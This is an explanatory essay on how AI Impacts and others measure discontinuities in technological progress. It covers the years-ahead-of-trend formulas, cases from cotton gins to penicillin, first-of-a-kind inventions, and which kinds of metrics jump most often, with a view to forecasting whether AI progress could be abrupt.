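# Choosing Metrics to Detect Jumps in Progress: Scientific Discoveries and Engineering Improvements

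## What a technological discontinuity is and how its size is measured

A technological discontinuity is an abrupt advance that takes some measure of progress far above the level expected from its earlier trend. For example, passenger liners had been crossing the Atlantic a little faster each decade for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across it in 1919. They flew a modified bomber and took around 16 hours, travelling at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts the flight among ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress on some measure at once. The flight was a jump in crossing speed, but it did not increase the number of passengers who crossed that year or lower the price of a ticket. Deciding whether an invention was a discontinuity therefore requires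 choosing a quantity, projecting its earlier trend, and measuring how far the invention exceeded that projection.

People count past jumps largely because they want to know whether progress in artificial intelligence might jump too. Much of the evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group reasoned that if advanced AI arrived in a large discontinuity, it would be more likely to shift power, come sooner than forecast and be dangerous. In that case, the group argued, researchers would do better to study how to prepare than to work out when present trends will reach human ability. The frequency of jumps in other technologies gives a starting estimate, which evidence about AI itself can raise or lower. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of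 AGI* (2018), also by AI Impacts, reviews arguments that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is more prone to jumps than other technologies. The group found none of them convincing but called the question open, so it relies mostly on the historical record.

### Metric, prior trend and discontinuity

A metric is a quantity tracked over time to show progress, such as the height of the tallest building or deaths from a disease per 100,000 people. For technologies it is often a record, meaning the best that anyone had achieved by each date. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets a cautious rule for old and patchy data, under which researchers enter the highest value they are confident had been reached. They enter a 1909 value known only to be between 10 and 12 as 10, and they date progress known only to have happened between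 2010 and 2015 to 2015.

The prior trend is the line or curve that a researcher fits to the metric's values before the event. Researchers at AI Impacts assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else, and they favored the exponential when in doubt. They also had to decide how far back the trend should reach. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, a researcher judging a value from 1992 might start the trend in 1967 and ignore the flat years. They then calculated the average progress between the trend's first and last points, without computing a line of best fit. Nearly all of the judgment is in choosing the trend's shape and starting date, and a different curve can greatly change the result.

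A discontinuity is progress far above the prior trend, and its size is how many years earlier the progress came than expected from that trend. Measuring size in years allows a bridge to be compared with a superconductor (a material that conducts electricity without resistance), even though the bridge's span is measured in feet and the superconductor's temperature in kelvin.

### The calculation

If past progress followed a straight line, the formula is:

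years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed since the last value

Dividing the gain by the old rate of progress gives the time the old trend would have needed to produce it, and subtracting the time that actually passed gives the size of the discontinuity. AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800 because of a new development. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Equivalently, the old trend would have reached 610 units by now and needed another 95 years to reach 800.

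Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. Equal stretches of time then multiply the metric, so the calculation uses logarithms:

years early = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ past growth rate − years elapsed since the last value

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of the metric. For slow growth, this is almost the same as the yearly percentage increase.

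Cotton ginning, the removal of seeds from raw cotton, gives a real case. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* tracks the pounds of cotton that one person could gin in a day. The best credible figure was 32.5 pounds in 1747 and 125 pounds in 1788. By 1795 it was 333 pounds, on an improved version of the gin that Whitney had invented two years earlier. Between 1747 and 1788 the logarithm of the figure rose by about 0.033 a year. The step from 125 to 333 is a rise of about 0.98, or 30 years of growth at that pace. Seven years had passed, so the improved gin came about 23 years early. (A straight line through the same two earlier points would have made it about 85.)

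No credible figure survives for Whitney's original machine, so the researchers considered a range of possibilities. If it matched the improved version, it came 25 years early, because it appeared two years before that version. If it accounted for half of the gain, it came 13 years early. To reflect this uncertainty, they estimate that it came 10 to 25 years early.

Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, a long stall followed by a sudden catch-up does not count as a discontinuity. Suppose the metric in the first example had stayed at 600 for a century before jumping to 800. The gain equals 100 years of progress on the old trend, but 100 years have passed, so the result is zero. The change would have looked abrupt at the time, but the method measures how far ahead of the trend progress came, and this progress was exactly on trend. The result also depends on the researcher continuing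 to use the old trend through the stall. AI Impacts notes that after some slow years a steep trend can start to look like noise in a flatter one, and against a flatter trend the same catch-up would count as a jump.

The Washington Monument is a real example of this subtraction. When builders finished it in 1884, it was about 169 metres tall, some 9 metres above a record that had stood since 1311. Structures had grown taller by an average of only about 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, and at that pace 9 metres equals nearly 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years since the previous record leaves the monument 106 years ahead of the trend. That puts it among the large discontinuities that AI Impacts lists, even though it was only about 6% taller than the previous record holder. Measuring in years can make a modest gain look large when past progress was very slow.

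### Cut-offs and the "robust" judgment

AI Impacts ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of earlier progress. It called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate, one of at least 100 years large, and either kind substantial. The ten-year cut-off leaves out some jumps that stand out on a graph, such as a 2007 leap by chess programs that AI Impacts put at a little over five years.

Judging a point also requires at least two earlier points, since a single value gives no rate. The researchers excluded points where they suspected that earlier data were missing, or where the value was too ambiguous. In a few cases they worked around missing data. For example, they had no long record of ship sizes in general to compare with the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, but they had one for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The largest ship in the world is always at least as large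 as the largest in the Royal Navy, and the two were about the same size just before the *Great Eastern*, so the general trend could not have been much steeper than the naval one. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the naval trend.

Size alone is a poor guide when the earlier data are sparse or noisy, because almost any new point will then miss the trend line drawn through them. Grace gives the example of book production in Europe, for which the researchers had one figure every fifty or one hundred years. With data that coarse, a point that lands a century ahead of the best guess now and then is not very surprising. She therefore marked as robust the discontinuities that lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

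This judgment strongly affected the results. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities that AI Impacts found, 39 were large, but only 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 88 came from 63 events, since one event can cause a jump in several metrics. Grace prefers to count events because anyone can define many similar metrics, and each would add another discontinuity to the tally. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and five more produced moderate robust ones. She expected more careful work to correct many details, but said she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

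### When a jump becomes a new trend

After a jump, a researcher has to decide whether to expect the old slow trend to resume or faster progress to continue. AI Impacts' rule was to keep the old rate after one discontinuity but, if there had been two in a row, to start a new trend at the third point.

The rule makes a large difference for cotton gins. Measured against an old growth rate of around 0.05% a year, the foot-powered gin of 1747 and Joseph Eve's mill gin of 1788 were each more than a thousand years early, although AI Impacts warned that gaps in its early data could easily explain both results. For Whitney's gin, the most famous of the three, AI Impacts had switched to the faster rate, so its measured jump was the smallest. Against the old rate, it too would have been more than a thousand years early.

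The pyramids of Egypt show how unclear a trend can be just after a jump. According to Grace, the record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres around 2650 BC. The next record, the pyramid at Meidum, also counts as a large discontinuity because the calculation still uses the old rate. Grace did not mark it as robust because the trend after Djoser was uncertain.

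Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is often a sign of more fast progress to come, which a single figure for the size of the jump does not capture.

### One invention, many metrics

All of this assumes that the researcher has already settled on a metric, and most inventions offer a wide choice. AI Impacts lists eight quantities on which a new cotton gin might bring progress:

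- the cotton it can gin per minute in perfect laboratory conditions
- the cotton that users actually gin per day
- the cotton that users gin per day for each worker
- the same figure, adjusted for the quality of the cotton and of the workers
- the cost of producing one dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries to workers from ginning
- the number of gins in use
- the value of cotton

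Even these are not fully specific, because they don't state where the figures come from. They can also show jumps of quite different sizes for the same machine. Whitney's gin came 10 to 25 years early when measured in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, a metric AI Impacts used because writers of the time often reported it. The researchers thought the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton was closer to what people were trying to improve, but they couldn't find clear data on it.

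Pounds per person leaves out several things that affect cost, including the price of the machine, the animals or water power that replaced some of the workers, and the injuries that older gins caused. Most of these omissions probably make Whitney's gin look worse than it was, though it also damaged the cotton fibre. Some growers went on using foot gins for at least sixty years, which would be strange if the new machine had been far cheaper for everyone, but most plantations had one of the new gins within about five years. US cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued along much the same path afterwards. The researchers tentatively doubted that the gin was a large discontinuity in cost, though they allowed that it might have been a moderate one.

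There are so many possible metrics that someone looking for a jump could find one almost anywhere. AI Impacts tried to guard against this by excluding metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. Its methodology page gives the example of seltzer deliveries to one street after a household there discovers a cheap supplier. It also excluded quantities that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and slight variations on a metric already known to contain a jump. Finally, it excluded metrics that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because the first unit is infinitely many years ahead of a flat trend.

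### How the cases were chosen

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. These came from questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, readers responding to a bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers kept the cases for which they could find data, and around fifty suggestions remained unfinished. They wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen, and they said their choice of cases was likely to be heavily skewed towards jumps.

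AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in 21 areas and found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32%). Because the group went looking for jumps, a typical trend should contain them less often. AI Impacts therefore describes the results as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends.

The bound is loose partly because some errors have the opposite effect. The researchers followed some trends for only a limited period and may have missed jumps outside it. The robust label also excludes jumps that may have been real but were poorly recorded. The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes this complaint in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, noting that the list omits the fall in book prices after the printing press.

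Sempere tried to estimate how common discontinuities are from a list that wasn't compiled to find them. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none, and he judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had a big one. He guessed that a third of the big ones would hold up under the scrutiny that AI Impacts applied, which gives a rate of 4 in 50, or 8%. The sample is less biased than a list of suspected jumps, but the judgments are quicker and more subjective, and Sempere suspected that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many discontinuities.

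In reply to Sempere, someone who had worked on the AI Impacts cases pointed out that his sample mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many separate technologies, so it will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of them. The commenter thought AI could plausibly be treated as a broad field. In that case, a rate as high as the one AI Impacts found might be about right for AI, though many of the jumps could be in unimportant parts of the field.

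## First-of-a-kind inventions that have no earlier trend

Every calculation in the AI Impacts investigation needs a past rate of progress. Some inventions have none, because they give people an ability that nobody had before. Examples include the first aeroplane, the first drug to cure a bacterial disease, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times in a test tube. The natural metric for such a first-of-a-kind capability is zero until the invention and above zero afterwards, which is why people also call it a zero-to-one change. People often most want to measure inventions like these, but the formula cannot handle them as they stand.

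### Why a flat metric breaks the formula

Suppose that for fifty years drugs cure 0% of patients with an infection, and then a new drug cures 60%. The straight-line formula divides the gain by the past yearly rate, so here it divides 60 by zero. This has no answer because no number of years at zero progress adds up to 60 points. If the cure rate had been rising by 0.1 points a year, the new drug would be equal to 600 years of progress, and at 0.01 points a year it would be equal to 6,000. The result grows without limit as the past rate approaches zero, so people loosely call the jump infinite.

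The exponential formula has the additional problem that it takes the logarithm of the new value divided by the last value, and the last value is zero. Writing the expression as the difference between two logarithms doesn't help, because zero has no logarithm. A researcher could replace 0% with a tiny figure, but the result would depend heavily on which one. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.4 with 0.1% and 11.0 with 0.001%, and the data provide no basis for choosing between these figures.

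Starting above zero does not fix the problem. Suppose that 20% of patients recover from the infection without any drug, that this share stays the same for fifty years, and that the new drug raises it to 80%. The logarithm is now defined, at ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39, but the past growth rate and the past yearly gain in points are both still zero, so both formulas still divide by zero. Older methods therefore give a trend only if they were improving.

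If the earlier trend is almost flat, the size of the jump can be calculated, but the result is unstable. Suppose doctors recorded a recovery rate of 20% at the start of the fifty years and 21% just before the drug arrived. The rate rose by 0.02 points a year, so the jump from 21% to 80% equals 2,950 years of progress at that rate. If the later figure had been 22%, the jump would equal 1,450 years. A difference of one patient in a hundred roughly halves the result, and few old hospital records are that accurate.

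### How AI Impacts treats these cases

Two of the AI Impacts rules keep such cases out of the results. One requires at least two earlier data points, because a metric with only one known value may have been rising for centuries without the researchers knowing. The other excludes metrics that start from zero, which covers cases where the researchers know there was no earlier progress. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootrs, a brand of kick scooter, which rose from zero when the makers finished the first one.

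Every metric that starts at zero must rise from it at some point, so these changes are about as common as metrics. If counted, they would greatly outnumber jumps in established trends, which AI Impacts thinks are rare. The group said it wanted to treat the two kinds separately, not ignore first-of-a-kind inventions. It also noted that broader metrics, such as the number of scooters of any brand, rise from zero less often, though this must still happen occasionally.

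The rule is sensible for counting jumps in established trends, but it limits what we can conclude from the count. Leaving out the first Xootr does no harm, but the rule also leaves out the first scooter and the first drug of a new kind, which are the sort of events a person asking about sudden change may have in mind. Neither the finding that 32% of the trends contained a large and robust discontinuity nor the claim that jumps are rare covers such events.

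### Which antibacterial drug came first

Antibacterial drugs show how hard it can be to say which invention was the first of its kind. In *What was the Golden Age of Antibiotics*, Dattani (2024) calls Salvarsan the first effective treatment for syphilis and the first synthetic antibiotic used in medicine. The German scientist Paul Ehrlich identified this arsenic compound in 1910 after testing hundreds of others. Syphilis is a bacterial disease, so Salvarsan was an antibacterial drug, but it did little against most common bacterial infections.

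Prontosil worked much better than earlier antibacterials against blood poisoning, pneumonia and infected wounds. Gerhard Domagk and his colleagues at the German chemical company IG Farben developed it from a dye and announced it in 1935. The body breaks it down and releases a sulfonamide, the active part, which gave its name to the sulfa drugs that followed. Someone who takes "the first antibacterial" to mean the first drug for such infections will probably choose Prontosil.

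There are older candidates too. Dattani mentions mouldy bread and medicinal soil, which people in ancient Egypt, Greece and China put on wounds and which probably contained antibiotic compounds. Doctors treated syphilis with mercury for centuries. Around 1900, the German doctor Rudolf Emmerich treated patients with pyocyanase, a bacterial extract, with inconsistent results, and doctors also used urotropine, a synthetic compound, to disinfect the urinary tract.

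Each candidate is the first member of some class, and the choice of class decides the answer:

| Class | First member | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies that probably contained an antibacterial substance | Mouldy bread and medicinal soil | Ancient |
| Standard drugs for a bacterial disease, whether or not they worked well | Mercury, for syphilis | Before the 16th century |
| Synthetic drugs that cure a bacterial disease | Salvarsan | 1910 |
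| Synthetic drugs that work against many common infections | Prontosil | 1935 |
| Purified microbial substances that safely treat infections inside the body | Penicillin | 1941 (first patient) |

Salvarsan and Prontosil count as antibiotics in the wide sense of the word but not in the narrow sense, which covers only substances that one microbe produces and that harm others. Oliveira (2020), in *The Forgotten Origins of Antimicrobial Resistance*, notes that the concept has changed over time and that most histories start the "antibiotic era" in the 1940s, with penicillin. He argues for an earlier start, partly because people now think of drug resistance as typical of the antibiotic era, and doctors were already discussing syphilis that resisted arsenic drugs before 1940.

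The Embryo Project Encyclopedia accurately calls penicillin one of the first medications that could safely and effectively treat acute bacterial infections. The words "safely" and "acute" distinguish penicillin from Salvarsan, which was toxic and treated syphilis, a disease that can last for years.

These are all reasonable ways to use the words, but they give strange results when someone calculates a discontinuity. Penicillin makes an infinite jump in the share of patients cured by microbial substances. If the metric is the share cured by any antibacterial drug, then Salvarsan or an earlier remedy makes the infinite jump, and penicillin is a later improvement that might have a finite size. Whether a drug makes an infinite jump therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the category, and almost any new drug will make one if the category is narrow enough.

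### Widening the class to every treatment

The obvious remedy is to widen the class to include whatever people did before. For bacterial infections, the metric would then be how well any treatment worked, so the baseline would no longer be zero.

Serum therapy is the strongest predecessor. In 1890 Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato reported that blood serum from animals immune to diphtheria or tetanus could protect other animals. Within a few years doctors were injecting children who had diphtheria with serum from immunised horses. Antibodies in the serum neutralised the toxin that the bacteria released but did not kill the bacteria, so the serum does not count as an antibacterial drug. It still saved patients with a bacterial disease well before Salvarsan. Doctors later used other serums against some kinds of pneumonia.

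In the 1860s, Joseph Lister began treating surgical wounds with carbolic acid, an antiseptic, and fewer patients died of infection after operations. Other doctors tried injecting disinfectants or giving them by mouth, but most of these chemicals poisoned people as readily as bacteria. Antiseptics therefore made substantial progress on a metric of deaths from infected wounds, but almost none on a metric of cures for infections that had already spread through the body.

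Many patients also recover or survive without any treatment. According to Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, untreated syphilis kills between 8% and 58% of those who have it. Survival without treatment is therefore already between 42% and 92%, so a perfect cure would raise this metric by only 8 to 58 percentage points.

A usable trend needs more than a list of predecessors, though. Serum therapy for diphtheria, antiseptics in surgery, and Salvarsan for syphilis improved outcomes at different times. A metric that covers all bacterial infections mixes these advances with changes in which diseases people caught. A metric for a single disease avoids this problem, but for some diseases it may be flat until the first good drug. Counting spontaneous recoveries may put such a metric at 20% instead of zero, but if it stays at 20%, its rate of improvement is still zero.

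Syphilis has the clearest line of successive treatments. Mercury had terrible side effects and may not have helped much. Salvarsan replaced it in 1910, and doctors later combined Salvarsan and similar arsenic drugs with the metal bismuth. Penicillin followed in 1943. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a tentative guess that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the overall cost of treatment, including suffering and side effects. It describes both penicillin and Salvarsan, introduced only about thirty years earlier, as huge improvements. If Salvarsan is included in the class of treatments, penicillin looks like the second large step in a fast trend.

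The data are much sparser than this history. AI Impacts could find counts of American syphilis cases only from 1941, three years before the mass production of penicillin was well under way. The researchers also worried that penicillin might already have affected the 1943 figure, which would leave no earlier trend. Their series of American syphilis deaths starts in 1916, which provides a quarter of a century of data from before penicillin. But that is six years too late to show a trend before Salvarsan, which has the better claim to be the first of its kind.

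A period of little progress can still give a rough minimum for the size of a jump. In an earlier attempt at the penicillin case, Grace considered a measure that counts patients who gave up treatment as failures, on which penicillin seemed to do about four times as well as the drugs before it. She reasoned that if there had been little progress on this measure since Salvarsan, penicillin was worth at least thirty years of progress and perhaps much more. The estimate holds without an exact past rate, as long as thirty years of work had produced less improvement than penicillin did at once. She did not have the data to check whether progress had been slow, so her estimate depends on an untested assumption.

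### The argument that a new technology can "start high"

When zero-to-one changes are excluded, people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive abruptly can still make an argument that AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first roller coaster took the number of roller coasters from zero to one, which is uninteresting. But it also took the greatest joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount, which might have been large. Some new technology might likewise take a very important metric from zero to a high value at once. The rarity of jumps in established trends would be no evidence against this, since the researchers had removed such cases before counting.

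"High" here means high in effect on society, because measuring a jump's size in years is useless when the past trend is flat. New technologies have many characteristics, and some start at substantial values. The first plane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and people did not work up to that width from tiny planes. A plane's width has little effect on society, but the argument is that if unimportant metrics can start high, important ones might too.

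AI Impacts gives three reasons why someone might expect this of AGI. First, AGI would belong to an unusually novel class, so it is more likely to be the first entry on some metric. Second, a fully developed version would far exceed present abilities, so even the simplest working version might have large effects. Third, it may be hard to build a version of AGI that works, but works badly. AI Impacts said it did not fully understand this last reason. One reading is that development could pass through stages that are of no use to anyone, just as half a word processor would be useless.

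AI Impacts replies that an important gain should also appear on some broader metric that already had a history. If a new trait of AGI were going to revolutionise the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump as well, and people have been improving that ability for a very long time. The high starting points the group can think of are unimportant, and it thinks this is no coincidence, because people have usually already been pursuing the things that matter to them by other means. The width of a plane could start high because nobody had been trying to make wide things fly.

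The reply is compatible with sudden, important inventions, but their jumps would appear in broader metrics, where discontinuities are again expected to be rare. It depends on the assumptions that a broader metric exists for every important gain and that the search for discontinuities would have noticed the jumps there. AI Impacts conceded that the second assumption might be false, because it might not have properly checked very broad metrics for jumps at the times when unusual technologies arrived. It also said it would take the "starting high" argument more seriously if someone found an important metric that started high without any jump in a broader one.

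### Testing the reply on real inventions

The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how a broader metric can have an earlier trend. The number of words sent by cable between New York and London was zero until 1858, but people could already send letters by ship, and the fastest ships took over a week (Grace, 2020). The speed of a short message across the Atlantic therefore had a trend going back centuries, and AI Impacts calculated that the first cable was 2,085 years ahead of it.

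Nuclear weapons also fit, depending on the broader metric. They were the first weapons to use nuclear fission, but explosives already had a long record of energy released per unit of weight, and the first bombs were about 7,000 years ahead of that trend. The same researchers found no clear progress in energy released per dollar. This doesn't contradict the reply, which requires only that some broader metric jump.

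Flight is more complicated because it involved two inventions, the balloon in 1783 and the aeroplane in 1903. A balloon flight in 1784 was more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in the greatest height to which any man-made means had lifted an object, a metric that existed long before balloons. The first aeroplane caused no such jump in altitude. A balloon had already reached 7,280 metres in 1803, and no aeroplane appears among the six altitude discontinuities that AI Impacts lists. The airspeed records that the researchers used begin with the first aeroplane, so they contain no earlier trend to compare it with. Aeroplanes did cause a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, a broader metric with a longer history, but only sixteen years later, once they had improved enough.

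For PCR, the broader metric would be the time or cost of making many copies of a particular piece of DNA. Biologists could already do this before the 1980s by inserting the DNA into bacteria and letting them multiply, but that took days or weeks, whereas PCR takes hours. If the reply is right, PCR should show a jump on this metric, which is plausible. Checking would require a dated series of times or costs for the older method, and PCR is not among AI Impacts' 21 cases. Sempere instead counted PCR among his big discontinuities because it made many other technologies possible, including HIV tests and the analysis of ancient DNA. Each of those would need its own broader metric.

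Broad metrics such as the national death rate can miss the early effect of a new drug like penicillin. In March 1942 doctors used half of the total American supply of penicillin on a single patient, Anne Miller, and by June there was enough for about ten people. However well the drug worked, it could not have changed the national death rate that year. AI Impacts also points out that a gradual fall in deaths could reflect slow institutions, even if penicillin was a radically better drug for the people who got it.

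Broadening a metric to cover more methods, such as every treatment for syphilis, supplies the history that a new invention lacks. Broadening it to cover more of the world, such as every death in the country, is not useful here. The result then also depends on how long it takes to manufacture the invention and bring it into use, so a real jump in what doctors could do may not show up. The profit example in the reply from AI Impacts broadens the metric in both ways at once, which makes the reply harder to test than it seems.

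None of these inventions is a counterexample of the kind AI Impacts asked for, but the test is fairly weak, because anyone who already knows an invention was important can usually find a broader metric on which it jumped. Where there is no record, as with PCR, AI Impacts' reply may be true but cannot be checked. The reply is more persuasive as advice on where to look than as evidence that first-of-a-kind inventions rarely matter at once.

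### Zero-to-one changes that mattered at once

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who expects progress in AI to be fairly smooth, went through Sempere's list of technologies and separated two kinds of zero-to-one change. The Wright brothers' aeroplane made little difference to anything people cared about when it first flew, and as far as he knew, not many people had been working on flight. He put PCR in the same group because he thought almost nobody had been trying to do what it did. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had a huge effect immediately. A count that treats both kinds alike is a poor measure of how often a new kind of technology changes the world as soon as it arrives.

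Shah's explanation is that when many people are trying to improve something, they will have found the easy improvements already, so the next one is likely to be modest. When few people have tried, a large first step is less surprising and also less informative about fields where many people are working. He applied this to petroleum, which Sempere had counted as a big discontinuity. Petroleum use may well have jumped, as use does whenever a better technology replaces a worse one, but Shah thought the relevant question was whether there was a jump in the ability to heat a home or travel a long distance. People had been trying to improve those abilities all along, which is a reason to expect smooth progress on this broader metric.

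Nuclear weapons don't fit that explanation well, because governments put enormous effort into the bomb and still got a large jump. Shah attributes the jump to a "physics hack", a new physical principle that makes far more possible than the old one did. He thinks people might be able to foresee such cases from the physics, but acknowledges that this could be hindsight. He therefore expects AI systems to gain particular abilities abruptly, such as arithmetic in language models, but doesn't expect a jump in their overall usefulness.

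Rob Bensinger, who debated the question with Shah, gave history less weight. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that people will one day use entirely new physics to build a bomb that can destroy a city. He argued that the power of the first such bomb depends on the physics, and that past records for ships and buildings are almost useless for predicting it. Shah replied that those records still give a starting estimate (he used 5% as an illustration), and that a detail like "entirely new physics" is a good reason to move away from it. They disagree about whether AGI resembles the bomb in this respect or is a scaled-up version of existing AI, and no choice of metric can settle that.

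Whether an invention mattered at once also depends on which event counts as the invention. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, the first patient received it in 1941, and it became widely available to the American public in 1945. Penicillin mattered almost immediately if its invention is dated to mass production, but only after well over a decade if it is dated to Fleming's observation. A researcher who uses Shah's distinction should choose the starting event before looking at the effects.

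### The available choices

A researcher can exclude the invention. This suits a study of how often established trends jump, if the researcher reports how many cases were excluded and why. It is a poor choice for measuring how much a particular invention changed, because inventions are excluded for missing data or a flat trend, regardless of how large their effects were.

Widening the metric is usually better when older methods served the same purpose and were improving. The wider metric should cover more methods but the same group of users, so that it compares a drug with other treatments given to similar patients. It also helps to choose the wider metric before seeing how the invention scores on it. A related series can sometimes substitute for a missing one, as data on Royal Navy warships did for data on ships in general.

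A third possibility is to track a precursor quantity that developers were improving before the invention became useful. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) did this for the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air and has run on an industrial scale since 1913. Cheap synthetic fertiliser looked new because earlier processes were barely affordable, but the energy needed to capture a given amount of nitrogen had already been falling. The Haber process cut it by around 60% compared with a method developed eight years earlier, which had apparently cut it by at least half compared with one from two years before that.

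If the earlier cut was exactly half, the Haber step equals about 2.6 years of progress under the exponential formula. Eight years had passed, so on this metric it came about five years late. AI Impacts read the figures from a hard-to-read graph, and has since tentatively withdrawn its verdict because of a complication with the data. The case is still a useful example of a precursor, because the researchers thought the Haber process was probably an ordinary improvement that happened to bring the cost within reach. A smooth precursor suggests that people could have foreseen the invention, but it doesn't measure how much difference the invention made to farmers.

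The same approach could apply to Salvarsan. Ehrlich compared his candidate drugs by the ratio between the dose that cured an infected animal and the dose the animal could tolerate. A dated record of the best ratio so far would start well before any compound was fit for patients, and it might show whether Salvarsan was a jump or another step in steady progress.

When there is no wider metric and no precursor with a record, the researcher can report the absolute gain and give no figure in years. For example, AI Impacts had seen a claim that the proximity fuse, which sets off a shell near its target, at least doubled the number of aircraft shot down per shell fired. AI Impacts didn't know the earlier trend. The claimed gain is still useful information, but converting it into years would require making up an earlier rate of progress.

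For the imaginary infection, the report would state that recovery rose from 20% to 80% after fifty years without change, and would list the treatments that had failed to raise it. Readers could use this to compare the drug with other treatments for the same disease, but not with a bridge or a superconductor, which measuring in years would allow. The description would change little if someone found an old hospital record that put the earlier figure at 21%.

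## Metrics of scientific discovery and metrics of finished products

Even when a metric has a usable record, the size of a jump depends on what kind of thing the metric describes. The highest superconducting temperature describes materials in a laboratory, while the price of a hospital scanner describes something people buy. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in two ways to see where jumps were most common. One way was by subject matter:

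- technical metrics describe basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of a light source
- product metrics describe usable goods or services, such as the height of the tallest building
- industry metrics describe a whole industry, such as the total number of books produced
- societal metrics describe society at large, such as deaths from syphilis

The other way was by how much of the purpose behind the work the metric captures:

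- a feature is one good quality that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship
- a performance proxy roughly matches the purpose, such as the cotton that one person can gin in a day
- a value proxy roughly matches the overall worth after costs, such as the price of books after inflation

Each trend has one label from each list. Cotton ginned per person per day is a product performance proxy. The cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton would be a product value proxy, because it would also reflect wages and the price of the machine.

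### Where the jumps were

Most of the trends fell into three of the possible combinations. The table counts every jump of at least ten years. Large jumps are those of at least a hundred years.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 (81%) | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 (50%) | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
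| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 (13%) | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

Product features had more than four times as many jumps per trend as technical features, even though science has a reputation for sudden breakthroughs and engineering for steady refinement. Grace noted that product trends were less than twice as likely as technical ones to have any jump, so most of the difference came from repeated jumps in the same trends.

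We can conclude little from the low figures in the bottom row. All five of those jumps came from one series, the number of books produced in Western Europe. Only three of the 38 trends were value proxies, and none of those three had a jump. Grace pointed out that value proxies were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to miss jumps in them.

### Whether scientific metrics really jump less

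The sample is small. Seventeen of the 24 features had a jump. If those 17 had been chosen at random, they would have included four or fewer of the eight technical features about 13% of the time. The difference between 81% for product features and 50% for technical features could easily be luck.

Most of the difference in jumps per trend, which looks more decisive, comes from a few groups of similar trends. The nine trends in the record size of ships, structures and bridges had 51 of the 73 jumps in product features. The other seven product features averaged 3.1 jumps each. Three of those seven, the speeds at which passengers, messages and military payloads crossed the Atlantic, had 16 jumps. The remaining four had six jumps, or 1.5 per trend, all in altitude records.

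Many of the trends also overlap. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as three jumps because it broke all three of AI Impacts' records for the height of structures. Among the technical features, overlap instead inflates the number of trends without a jump, since three of the four are different measures of particle accelerators.

Grouping the trends by subject removes this problem. The technical features cover five subjects: explosives, superconductors, particle accelerators, light intensity and slow light (techniques that slow a pulse of light in a material). Four of the five had at least one jump. The product features cover at least six subjects, and five had a jump. By this count, the two kinds of metric are about equally likely to jump.

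Not all of the technical jumps are convincing. AI Impacts calculated that the argon flashes of 1943, which were very brief and intense bursts of light, came about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. It also found two jumps in the 1990s, of 22 and 37 years, in how much a material can slow light. Grace judged none of these jumps robust because the earlier trends were too unclear.

Of the ten events that produced large and robust jumps, eight did so in product features and two in technical features. That is one event for every two product features and one for every four technical features, but ten events are too few to establish a difference.

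Labeling the metrics also required judgment. AI Impacts' totals add up only if it counted the airspeed record as a performance proxy and the speed of crossing the Atlantic as a feature. But speed seems at least as close to the purpose of a transatlantic telegraph as to that of a plane. If the three Atlantic trends were counted as performance proxies, that category would have 2.0 jumps per trend instead of 0.3.

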